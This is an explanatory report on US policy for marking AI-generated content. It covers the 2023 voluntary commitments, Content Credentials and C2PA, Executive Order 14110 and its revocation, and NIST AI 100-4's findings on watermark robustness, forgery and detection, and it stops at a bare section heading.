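# The Content Authenticity Initiative and US policy on content provenance: the 2023 voluntary commitments, Executive Order 14110, NIST AI 100-4 and Adobe's proposals to Congress

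## Content Credentials, watermarks and the voluntary commitments of July 2023

Content provenance is the record of who or what made a piece of digital content, such as a photograph, video or sound recording, which tools they used, and how it was later edited. The subject is older than generative AI, but it became a matter of US federal policy in 2023, when officials wanted a way to distinguish synthetic content (images, video, audio or text that algorithms generate or significantly modify) from other content. That July, the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. An executive order followed in October, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a technical report in November 2024. The software company Adobe pressed for the same goal throughout, and also asked Congress for a new right to protect artists against AI imitation.

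In 2019, four years before the voluntary commitments, Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a membership body that promotes provenance tools and publishes open-source software for building them. The CAI's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* puts its membership at more than 6,000. People often use the CAI's name interchangeably with Content Credentials and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a separate organisation. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, C2PA writes the technical standard, the CAI promotes it and builds tools for it, and Content Credentials are the signed information about origin and edits that follows the standard and that the public sees.

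Anyone can use the C2PA standard for free without joining the coalition. Its steering committee includes most of the companies relevant here, including Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

### One image and its two marks

According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), images generated by ChatGPT now carry two marks that work in different ways.

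A watermark is information embedded in the content itself, such as in the pixels of an image. OpenAI marks images with SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind that changes the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice but leaves a pattern that software designed to detect it can find. The watermark can indicate that an image came from OpenAI, but little else.

The other mark is a Content Credential, which belongs to the wider family of provenance metadata: descriptive data about origin and edits, stored with a file or in an outside repository linked to it. C2PA (2025) describes how the parts fit together. The generating software first writes a list of assertions, which are statements about the file. Two of them are compulsory. One records actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the list to this particular file, typically by means of a hash, a short string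 computed from the file's data that comes out differently if anything in the data changes. A claim then gathers the assertions together, and a digital signature seals the whole. The signature is a cryptographic mark showing who signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. To find out whether the signer is who it appears to be, a checking program looks at the signer's certificate, the same kind that web browsers use to recognise a genuine site, and at C2PA's list of trusted issuers. (The watermark has to go in before the hash. Any later change to the pixels would break the match.)

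If the user then crops the flood picture in Photoshop, which supports the standard, the software can write a new credential that records the crop and lists the original image as its "parent". Further edits can add to this record, forming a chain. The credentials do not establish that what the picture shows is true. According to C2PA, a valid credential means only that the information is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that a known party signed it.

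When a user posts an image with Content Credentials on LinkedIn, a small "cr" pin may appear, which readers can open to see who signed the image. TikTok checks uploads for credentials and adds its own AI label if they include a declaration that AI made the content. But many platforms discard metadata, including the credentials, when they process an upload, to save bandwidth or protect privacy. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format also removes the credentials, and the image still looks the same.

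OpenAI added the watermark because it usually survives a screenshot, but it can fail too. The EBU (2026), the alliance of European public broadcasters, reviewed the main companies' detectors and warned that strong compression or heavy filtering could defeat SynthID. Its staff also saw Google's detector miss an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. Once both marks are gone, a checker cannot tell the flood picture from one that was never marked, so OpenAI's public checking tool gives no firm verdict when it finds nothing.

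C2PA partly addresses this problem by letting a publisher keep a copy of the credential in a registry. If the attached copy is lost, a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the image can be used to look up the registered one. IPTC describes the metadata as "removable by design", since plenty of legitimate software strips it. IPTC hopes that audiences will one day treat a missing credential as a warning, but that seems some way off.

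### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out the eight voluntary commitments of July 2023, which range from testing models and securing their weights to researching societal risks. The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fifth commitment covers provenance and watermarking in a single paragraph, much of which limits what the companies agreed to do.

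The companies committed to building mechanisms that let users understand whether "audio or visual content" is AI-generated. The commitment did not cover text, though some press reports gave a different impression. According to UPI's *IBM, Adobe Among Big Tech Companies Joining White House's AI Commitments* (2023), the pledge called for watermarking content from tools like ChatGPT and Midjourney. ChatGPT was then mainly a text chatbot, and Midjourney had not signed. The confusion probably came from the fact sheet that the White House (2023) issued with the second round of signatures, which shortened the phrase to "content". The pledge therefore left companies free not to mark text. OpenAI developed a text watermark but decided not to deploy it (*AI Watermarking*, 2026).

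Companies could choose "robust provenance, watermarking, or both", so they could meet the commitment with signed metadata alone, which disappears when a platform processes the file. A strict reading of "robust" might rule that out, but nobody defined the word.

Two conditions limit which systems are covered. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than the best that the industry had released at the time. For images, the White House named OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the example, so the text excluded DALL-E 2 and every weaker generator already on the market. Among the more powerful models, companies had to mark the output only of systems they introduced after developing their watermarking system. Read literally, the text let a company that was slow to develop a watermark also delay the duty to use one, and it set no date for either.

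The mark had to identify the service or model that created the content but did not have to identify the user. This is one of the better-judged parts of the paragraph, because provenance data can expose people who need anonymity. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker installs C2PA-enabled editing software, fills in her name, email address and country, and later wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously.

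Companies also agreed to develop "tools or APIs" for determining whether their own system had made a given piece of content. (An API is an interface that lets other software use a service.) The text does not require public access to them, so a detector that only the company's own staff could use would arguably have been enough.

An exemption covers audio and video that people can easily tell from reality, and content designed to be recognisable as the product of a company's AI, such as the default voice of an assistant. A cartoon would presumably qualify. A company would have to judge for itself whether each image or product qualifies.

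The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify whose regulations would count. Since August 2026, California and the European Union have imposed overlapping duties on many of the same companies. One could argue that the pledge has lapsed for those companies or that it continues until federal rules arrive, but there is no sign that anyone has needed to decide.

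On 12 September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which repeats the fifth commitment word for word but sets the threshold at each company's own most advanced model instead of the industry's. This test was stricter for companies behind the leaders. A new Adobe image generator that beat Adobe's previous best would be covered, even if a competitor already had a better one.

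### Whether they kept it

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to assess whether companies kept the commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scored 16 companies: the 15 signatories of 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Four indicators covered the fifth commitment: marking audio, marking visual content, building a detection tool, and working with industry peers on a common framework. The scores were based on what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on about three quarters of them, and resolved the rest with their co-authors.

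The fifth commitment had the highest average score of the eight, at 92.2%, compared with 53% across all the commitments. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full scores, partly because half of the 16 made no audio or visual models and so had nothing to mark. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 83.9%, still higher than for any other commitment. Apple scored zero, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

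Two features of the study's design probably inflate the companies' scores. The researchers gave a company its point for publishing documents that described a provenance system, and did not generate images to check for the marks. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against them. The scores also cannot show that the pledge caused anything. Adobe received the full score for provenance and 36.7% overall, roughly what one would expect of a company that had been promoting provenance since 2019 and signed a list of other promises along with it.

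In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) checked whether 50 widely used image generators marked their output. They chose the generators from search results, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They requested at least two pictures from each, one of "A PhD student" and one an obvious deepfake (usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's). They then searched the files for metadata, C2PA credentials and watermarks that had a public detector, and read each provider's documentation and any available code.

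Of the 50 systems studied, 19 (38%) used a machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata, five of them following the C2PA standard, and eight used an invisible watermark. Google's Gemini used both. Visible labels were rarer, appearing in nine systems. Users could remove the label in five of those by ticking a box or paying, which left four systems (8%) with a label that could not be removed either way.

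Eight of the ten providers that ran their own models in their own apps marked their images, including all the signatories in that group (OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Stability AI). Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which uses another company's model, also marked its images. Most of the unmarked images came from small apps whose makers had not signed the pledge. Many of those apps used models from a few large developers, but often without the developer's marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no marks in images from the three Stable Diffusion models they tried through Hugging Face's own interface, although Stability AI's DreamStudio app did apply one. Because the pledge focused on a company's own "systems", it left a large gap where other companies' apps used its models.

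The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) described a similar gap in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The consumer app attached Content Credentials to its clips, but the version OpenAI sold to software developers did not, and OpenAI did not share its detector for Sora's invisible markers.

The Post's main test examined what happens to marked content after upload. The 2023 commitments did not address this stage, because the companies promised to mark content but did not promise to display the marks. Reporters made one Sora clip, confirmed that it held a credential with the words "Issued by OpenAI", and posted it to eight social platforms with default settings. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. One clip is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result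 is fair evidence that ordinary uploading removed the credential at that time.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested a larger sample in October 2025. Its reporters published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, although both had signed the pledge and sit on C2PA's steering committee. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, acknowledged to Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent", and said that some platforms read the credentials for internal purposes without showing them to users.

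In March 2026, Indicator ran a second audit using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some of the remaining failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC noted that Meta AI marked its images as synthetic in an older kind of photo metadata, which Instagram recognised in some cases and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, so few people could see that the images were marked.

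Public detection tools came late, with OpenAI opening its checker in May 2026 and Meta and TikTok releasing theirs that summer. In August, Indicator and WITNESS surveyed 13 companies with large audiences and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator. According to the EBU review, Reuters had found in July that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta answered that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Most of these detectors also work only on content from their own company's products, so a reader may have to try several to check a suspicious picture.

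### Whether a promise was enough

Within days of the announcement, VentureBeat pointed out that the commitments were not enforceable and created no new regulation, and Michael Depp of the think tank CNAS complained in CNAS (2023) that the administration had mostly produced nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks. Depp added that going further would take an act of Congress. Later evidence supported this criticism. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it, so much of the record was still uncertain two years later. In response to the March 2026 audit, David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

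Defenders of the pledge mostly did not dispute that it lacked force, but said it was meant as a start. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, one of the signatories, called it a "small but positive first step", and Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also spoke of a first step. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* expressed hope that binding rules would follow. The White House had itself described the commitments in the July document as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

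What happened partly supports that defence. The large signatories did start marking images, several of them with a common standard, well before any law required it. OpenAI, for example, began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024. It is hard to say whether the pledge led them to do this, because they also had commercial reasons and European legislation was already on its way.

Text offers perhaps the closest thing to a natural comparison between voluntary commitments and law, because European law covers it but the 2023 pledge did not. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in October 2026, only in the EU, and said it did so to comply with the EU's AI Act. Masnick reports that Anthropic also began watermarking text because of the European rules. This suggests that legal duties led companies to do something they had already been free to do. But the law has not been sufficient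 either, since the seven companies without a public detector in August 2026 already appeared to be in breach of their obligations.

California and the European Union adopted binding rules, but Congress did not. The next federal step was Executive Order 14110, which the White House was already drafting when Adobe signed the voluntary commitments.

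## Executive Order 14110's section on synthetic content and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after Adobe joined the voluntary commitments. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can make agencies write reports, issue guidance or change how they buy things, but it can impose duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. DiResta and Willner (2023), in *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, noted that Biden relied mainly on existing powers of this kind because a gridlocked Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation within the year.

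In the order's opening principles, Biden promised to help develop labelling and provenance mechanisms so that Americans could determine "when content is generated using AI and when it is not". The instructions in section 4.5 were much narrower. They set up a sequence of reports and guidance, and only the government would eventually have to label its content.

### The two definitions

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines "synthetic content" as information "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". The definition includes text, which the voluntary commitments left out. It does not require the use of AI, so a photograph heavily retouched with conventional software would arguably count. The order does not define "significantly".

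The order defines "watermarking" as embedding information that is typically hard to remove in AI outputs, to verify their authenticity or their provenance, modifications or conveyance. Read literally, this excludes a mark that a camera embeds in a genuine photograph. That is a little odd, because section 4.5 was also meant to establish the authenticity of government content that was not synthetic. The exclusion probably made no practical difference, because section 4.5 mentions watermarking only once, as an example of how to label synthetic content. It lists authenticating content as a separate topic, and signed metadata such as Content Credentials would fall under that topic.

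### Four steps and 600 days

The section first required the Secretary of Commerce to submit a report to the national security adviser and the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management. The report had to identify existing and potential standards and tools for six purposes: authenticating content and tracking its provenance, labelling synthetic content, detecting it, preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, testing the software used for these purposes, and "auditing and maintaining" synthetic content.

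Commerce, working with OMB, then had to use the report to write guidance on existing tools and practices. OMB would then issue guidance to agencies on labeling and authenticating the content they "produce or publish". Finally, the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the rules for federal purchasing, had to "consider" amending those rules in light of the guidance.

| Step | Who had to act | Time allowed | Latest date | Outcome |
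|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on standards and tools | Commerce | 240 days from the order | 26 June 2024 | Submitted to the White House |
| Guidance on existing tools | Commerce, with OMB | 180 days from the report | 23 December 2024 | No document published under this heading |
| Guidance to agencies on their own content | OMB | 180 days from the Commerce guidance | 21 June 2025 | No sign of it before the revocation |
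| Possible change to purchasing rules | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | No deadline | None | No agency guidance to build on |

The dates in the table assume that each step took its full time. The time allowed for each step began only when officials had finished the previous one, so a late report would have delayed every later step. Even with no delays, the first three steps could take 600 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, after 448 days and five months before OMB's deadline on that schedule. Commerce and OMB could have worked faster than the order required, but the long schedule meant that the only step affecting what the public would see depended on who won the 2024 election.

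OMB's guidance was the only part of section 4.5 that would have led to labeling, and its stated purpose was public confidence in official government content. It would have covered official White House photographs and presumably AI-made illustrations in health department leaflets. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission. Section 4.5 did not require private companies to label their content or platforms to preserve or display labels. The council only had to consider changing purchasing rules, though a change might eventually have affected companies that sell to the government.

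### Watermarks on what agencies generate and buy

In Section 10.1 of the order, on the government's own use of AI, Biden separately directed OMB to make recommendations to agencies on "reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label output from generative AI". The same section called for mandatory risk-management practices where AI affects people's rights or safety, but watermarking was only a recommendation. In March 2024, OMB published its main guidance on agency use of AI, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10).

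A second OMB memorandum, *M-24-18* (2024), dated 24 September, went further than one would expect from the text of the order. It set rules for buying AI, some of which covered generative AI that an agency buys for general purposes and for use in more than one of its parts, such as a chatbot for office work across a whole department. Contracts for these systems had to require the vendor to mark any audio, images and video that people could not readily distinguish from reality. The vendor could use watermarks, cryptographically signed metadata or other technical means, but the mark had to identify the output as AI-generated, attribute it to a specific model and link it to other information about its origin or history.

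This resembles the fifth voluntary commitment, and likewise exempts obviously unreal content and leaves out text, but a contract would require the vendor to add the marks. In a footnote, OMB advised agencies to favour methods that survive ordinary changes such as cropping and resizing, advice that would count against relying on metadata alone. For other generative AI contracts, OMB only encouraged agencies to ask for the same terms. The closest thing to a binding federal rule on marking AI output therefore came from the order's procurement provisions, not its section on synthetic content.

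### The case for going first

The White House hoped the government would set an example. Arati Prabhakar, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a conference in December 2023 that every citizen should be able to recognise "the authentic material provided by their government". Sternlicht (2023) reported the remark in *White House tech policy director says every U.S. citizen must have the ability...* and added that neither Biden nor the order had given much detail about how, or how widely, the government would use watermarks.

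Starting with official content makes some sense because the government controls what it publishes and does not need the cooperation of people who make fakes. If agencies signed nearly everything they released, a supposed presidential announcement without a signature would look suspicious. But this works only if people check for the signature and it is still there when they do. Social platforms often strip Content Credentials, so signing alone would probably not have helped citizens who get official news from social media very much.

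*The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*, an MIT Technology Review article republished by the research institute TRAILS, reports that a senior official told journalists the White House planned to work with C2PA. C2PA was already in regular contact with the White House and the National Security Council. Its spokesperson disclosed no plans for federal agencies to use the standard, but called Content Credentials "ready for adoption today". If so, agencies could have begun a trial without waiting for two rounds of guidance.

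DiResta and Willner supported watermarking and thought the order gave useful official backing to what had mostly been an industry effort. Willner had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, and DiResta studied online manipulation at Stanford. They doubted that the people who did the most harm would ever use watermarks, since much of the abusive imagery came from open-source models whose users could leave the marks off. They also thought partial adoption was risky. Once platforms and readers come to rely on watermarks, an AI image without one may look genuine, and real photographs from older cameras might look fake because they lack credentials.

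DiResta and Willner cited evidence that such confusion had already begun: people dismissed authentic images of atrocities from the Israel–Hamas war as fakes after an AI detector wrongly flagged them. That kind of detector guesses from an image's characteristics and does not read a mark, so the example shows what a wrong verdict can do, not that watermarks fail. Their concern about partial adoption has held up better, since many of the image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested left no mark. DiResta and Willner wanted the government to put more into public education, which they found missing from the order.

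Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected to watermarking itself. Feizi had conducted two studies of the technique and told MIT Technology Review that false positives and false negatives were so common that a watermark provided "basically zero information". Feizi gave the example of a message that carried a hidden official White House watermark but was written by an adversary. Feizi also concluded from the studies that it is theoretically impossible for a watermark to be both invisible and tamper-proof.

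Forgery is the more serious of these problems for official content, because a forged watermark would make a fake look like it came from the government. But this problem applies to only one of the tools that section 4.5 covered, watermarking. As TRAILS noted, Feizi had not studied content authentication, the method behind Content Credentials. To forge a digital signature, an adversary would need the signer's secret key or a way to break the cryptography. Removing a signature is much easier, but that only leaves a genuine picture unverified. Feizi's objection is therefore a good reason not to use watermarks alone to prove that something is official. It is a weaker objection to labeling ordinary AI output with watermarks, since a mark that survives most casual handling may still be useful there.

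### Which steps the government completed

Commerce completed the first step. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, announced that Commerce had submitted its final report. It gave no date but said that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on schedule, which would mean Commerce submitted the report by 26 June 2024.

The submitted report is separate from NIST AI 100-4, the technical report that NIST, a part of the Department of Commerce, published on 20 November 2024. Commerce described the draft of NIST AI 100-4 as complementary to "a separate report", and NIST's status page, *Synthetic Content* (2023), explained that the public draft would inform the Secretary's report to the White House. The White House also announced the submission three weeks before NIST published the final version of NIST AI 100-4. The law firm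 Covington's *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) nevertheless treated the two reports as one, stating that the NIST publication fulfilled section 4.5(a).

It is less clear whether Commerce completed the second step. No published document is labeled as the section 4.5(b) guidance. Around January 2025, NIST's page on its work under the order, NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed only NIST AI 100-4 on this subject. That report, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), may have been the guidance. NIST called it its "first synthetic content guidance report", it came out a month before the deadline, and it covers the same six topics that the guidance had to cover. However, it is framed as an overview of technical approaches, and neither NIST nor Commerce seems to have identified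 it as the guidance that the order required. Officials may also have written guidance that they never released.

Even if NIST's publication did count, OMB's deadline for instructing agencies would have been 19 May 2025, four months after the revocation. There is no sign that OMB issued the instructions early. In October 2024 the White House said only that agencies were "working to use these tools" to help Americans recognise official communications. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) reports the outgoing administration's claim that it had met its goals under the order, except for a few with 2025 deadlines. OMB's labelling guidance would have been one of those exceptions, and without it the purchasing council had little to consider.

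### What the revocation ended

By revoking the order, Trump cancelled its instructions, so OMB no longer had to write the guidance. Revocation did not by itself withdraw documents that agencies had already issued. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, dealt with those documents. It required three White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate.

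The reviewers had little to undo in the work under section 4.5, which had produced a report to the White House and a nonbinding technical publication, NIST AI 100-4, that is still on NIST's website. More was lost in procurement, because Trump had specifically ordered both OMB memoranda revised within 60 days.

According to Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024), agencies had until 23 March 2025 to start including the required terms in new AI contracts. OMB rescinded the memorandum that contained them 11 days later, on 3 April. Few vendors probably signed a contract with the watermarking clause, especially since agencies had known since January that a revision was coming.

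The replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), has agency-wide requirements on privacy, intellectual property, government data and buying American products, but none on marking AI output. The closest provision is an instruction to consider whether contractors should have to disclose their use of AI in their work, though only to the agency and not to the public. OMB issued a companion memorandum on agencies' own use of AI the same day.

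### Federal proposals and state laws since 2025

The Trump administration's interest in synthetic media has been more in detecting fakes than in recording where content came from. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that fabricated evidence could disrupt court proceedings. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Ghavi and Katsuki, 2025) reports that the plan responded by recommending forensic standards for detecting deepfakes. A forensic examiner might use provenance data, but such standards would not require anyone to create it. The summary lists no recommendation that companies or agencies mark AI content. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, which suggests that the administration did not share the concern about misinformation that was one of the main motives for labelling in 2023.

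In March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations in *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its section on creators calls for protection against AI outputs that infringe their work, which is a separate issue from provenance. Some members of Congress want to go further on provenance. A bill published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) has a title on transparency about content provenance, with sections on developing standards and on research by NIST. If enacted, it would give a statutory basis to some of the work begun under section 4.5 of the executive order. Congress has not imposed a general duty on companies to mark AI-generated content.

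That leaves state law as the main source of binding provenance rules in the United States. The administration and its allies in Congress have tried to restrict state AI laws in general. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. A later version shortened the ban to at most five years and tied it to $500 million in federal funding, but Congress dropped it at the last moment. According to Ghavi and Katsuki, the ban targeted laws specific to AI and exempted generally applicable laws that did not unduly burden AI systems. It would probably have covered a statute like California's AI Transparency Act, which applies specifically to generative AI.

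The AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding, and limit funds where those rules might make the spending less effective. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's powers. Neither measure repeals a state law, but the first might discourage states that depend on federal grants from passing more AI rules.

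The 2026 framework would return to overriding state laws through Congress, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI policy documents. The framework had not become law when AGORA collected its copy on 1 July, and California's duties took effect a month later. Much would depend on how Congress worded any preemption. If it overrode the state provenance rules without replacing them with a federal one, American users would again depend largely on the 2023 promises and on whatever marks companies chose to carry over from their products in Europe.

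## What NIST AI 100-4 found about marking and detecting synthetic content

Executive Order 14110 produced one substantial public document on synthetic content, NIST AI 100-4, which came out two months before the order was revoked. It is an overview of techniques, not a standard or a binding rule, and NIST endorsed no product in it. It is mainly useful as a record of what researchers knew in 2024 about marking and detecting synthetic content. On several points, they knew less than those who drafted the voluntary commitments and the order seem to have assumed.

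### From draft to final text

NIST released a draft of AI 100-4 on 29 April 2024 and accepted comments until 2 June. According to NIST's list of submissions, Adobe and a group of three American music industry associations submitted comments on the last day. DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI 100-4 on Transparency and Synthetic Content* reports that the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published the final version on 20 November.

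In the draft, NIST listed "asserting ownership of content" among four aims for these techniques and named intellectual property as one area where synthetic content can do harm. It dropped both points from the final version, which left little in the report for artists and musicians worried about imitation. NIST also replaced a table of current adoption with a diagram of the stages from creation to consumption, and added a section on labels and how people interpret them. It added a warning that nobody had fully examined how well many of the techniques worked, and that most "may be years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices".

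The public comments probably explain only some of these changes. Partnership on AI's *PAI Comments to NIST Report on Reducing the Risks* (2024) asked NIST to use the terms "direct disclosure" (a label that people can see) and "indirect disclosure" (a mark that only machines read) consistently. NIST explained both terms in the new section on labels but mostly kept its own vocabulary. Verance (2024), which sells watermarking for broadcast television and so had a commercial interest, argued that marking genuine media mattered as much as marking synthetic media. The point is sound, and NIST treated provenance techniques as suitable for both.

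### Tracking, detection and a chapter on sexual abuse imagery

NIST AI 100-4 covers two main approaches to synthetic content, provenance data tracking and detection. Provenance data tracking means recording where content came from, with watermarks or metadata. Detection means working out afterwards whether content is synthetic, by looking for those marks, examining the content for traces of AI, or asking people to judge. The two overlap, since an invisible watermark is useless without a detector. NIST mentions education, regulation and market incentives as a third approach but leaves them mostly outside the report's scope.

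A separate chapter covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Labeling these images as AI-generated does little for the people depicted, who are humiliated either way. NIST found a lack of evidence that provenance labels reduce the harm, and warned that falsely labeling a real abuse image as AI-generated could make an investigation less likely.

Most of the chapter is therefore about prevention: filtering training data, blocking prompts and outputs, matching known images by their hashes, and testing models before release. Each method has gaps. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of web images and captions, contained real abuse images even though its developers had tried to remove explicit material. Even perfect filtering might not be enough, because a model can combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children and sexual images of adults. Reviewers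 usually cannot tell from an intimate image whether the person consented to it. Companies that test whether a model can produce child abuse material risk breaking the law if it does, since they have no legal immunity.

### How much a watermark can carry

NIST lists seven properties of a good watermark, among them that it survives ordinary editing (robustness), resists deliberate attack (security), does not visibly degrade the content, and can hold the information it needs to carry (capacity). Improving one property can weaken another. For example, storing the same information several times makes a watermark more robust but uses up capacity.

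The following numbers illustrate the trade-off and are not NIST's. Suppose that an image has room for 100 hidden bits, and that after compression the detector misreads each bit 20% of the time. If the designer stores every bit five times and the detector takes the majority, it gets a bit wrong only when at least three of the five copies fail. With independent errors, the probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

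or about 5.8%. The price is that the 100 bits now carry only 20 bits of information. That is enough to tell about a million values apart, which would do for naming the model but not for giving every image from a popular generator its own number. C2PA's method of recovering lost credentials through a watermark needs an identifier of roughly that second kind. Even at 5.8%, all 20 bits would come through correctly only about 30% of the time, so a real system would need a better error-correcting code than simple repetition.

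The figure of 100 bits is realistic. A benchmark from JPEG Trust requires each entrant to hide a random 100-bit sequence in an image, then measures the share of bits the detector misreads after a series of attacks. The 2026 programme of IEEE ICIP, an image-processing conference, included a contest based on criteria from the same international standards project.

A designer could also gain capacity by changing more of the image, but the changes would be easier to see. Some methods avoid part of this trade-off by hiding the information in features of the image that edits such as rotation do not change.

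Text is harder to watermark than images because it has fewer places to hide a mark and small changes are easier to notice. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among possible next words or parts of words. In one common scheme, the software uses the preceding text to sort the candidates into "green" and "red" lists, and nudges the model towards the green ones. A detector then checks whether the text contains more green choices than chance would produce. The scheme fails where only one continuation makes sense, as in completing "1 + 1 =". Most such watermarks carry no information beyond their own presence.

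Anthropic's planned text watermark also works through word choice. According to Bergmann's *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (2026), the company announced in August that future Claude models would carry it, and that the signal's strength would help show whether, or perhaps how much, Claude contributed to a passage.

### Rewriting, forgery and access to detectors

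NIST reported that researchers had consistently found most watermarking schemes of the time vulnerable to removal. For text, it cited an experiment in which repeated paraphrasing by another model cut detection to as low as 20% for passages of about 225 words. In more practical settings, paraphrasing made short texts much harder to detect but had only a slight effect beyond about 400 words, because longer texts contain more of the watermark signal. These results come from different experiments, so the difference between them can't be attributed to length alone.

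More recent figures suggest that the problem remains. Voss (2026), in *AI Content Detection via Watermarking Hits 95%*, reports 85% to 92% detection accuracy for Google's text watermark on unedited passages, with a significant drop after heavy rewriting or translation. This trade-press summary is weaker evidence than a published test. For images, Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, describes a mark meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, although the European broadcasters doubted in their review that it always does.

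Watermarks can also be forged, meaning that someone adds one to content that should not have it. In the image studies that NIST cited, forged watermarks reduced detectors' performance by around 5% to 20%, depending on the method. For some text watermarks, forgeries passed detection 80% of the time. NIST did not think this was necessarily a major security risk if the only aim was to separate AI text from human text, since the forged text was AI-generated anyway. Forgery matters much more when the watermark identifies a particular company, which could then be blamed for abusive material that its model never produced. A watermark that survives small edits makes this worse in one respect, because it also survives a small edit that turns a harmless answer into an offensive one.

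One remedy is to put a digital signature inside the watermark, but a common type of signature is 512 bits long, about five times the watermark's total capacity in the example above. NIST's figures on forgery reflect what was known in 2024, and its challenge on image watermarks, launched in October 2026, may eventually provide better ones.

NIST also saw a conflict between making detectors widely available and keeping them secure. If the information needed to read a watermark is public, many organisations can build detectors, but attackers can use it to forge marks or check whether they have removed one. If only the developer can read the watermark, users must trust that developer and use a separate checker for each company. Google has since eased this burden for some images. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google opened its detector worldwide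 on 7 October 2026 and that it recognises marked media from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. It does not cover other developers. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, dated 2 December 2026, announced another public checking page, for Mistral's own output.

Watermarks can also threaten privacy. A watermark that only signals its own presence reveals nothing about the user, but one with more capacity could hold an account number or other identifying details. This makes it more useful for tracing content but also more dangerous to someone who needs anonymity. People may not know the watermark is there, and unlike metadata, it is meant to stay when they share the file.

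### What a signature proves

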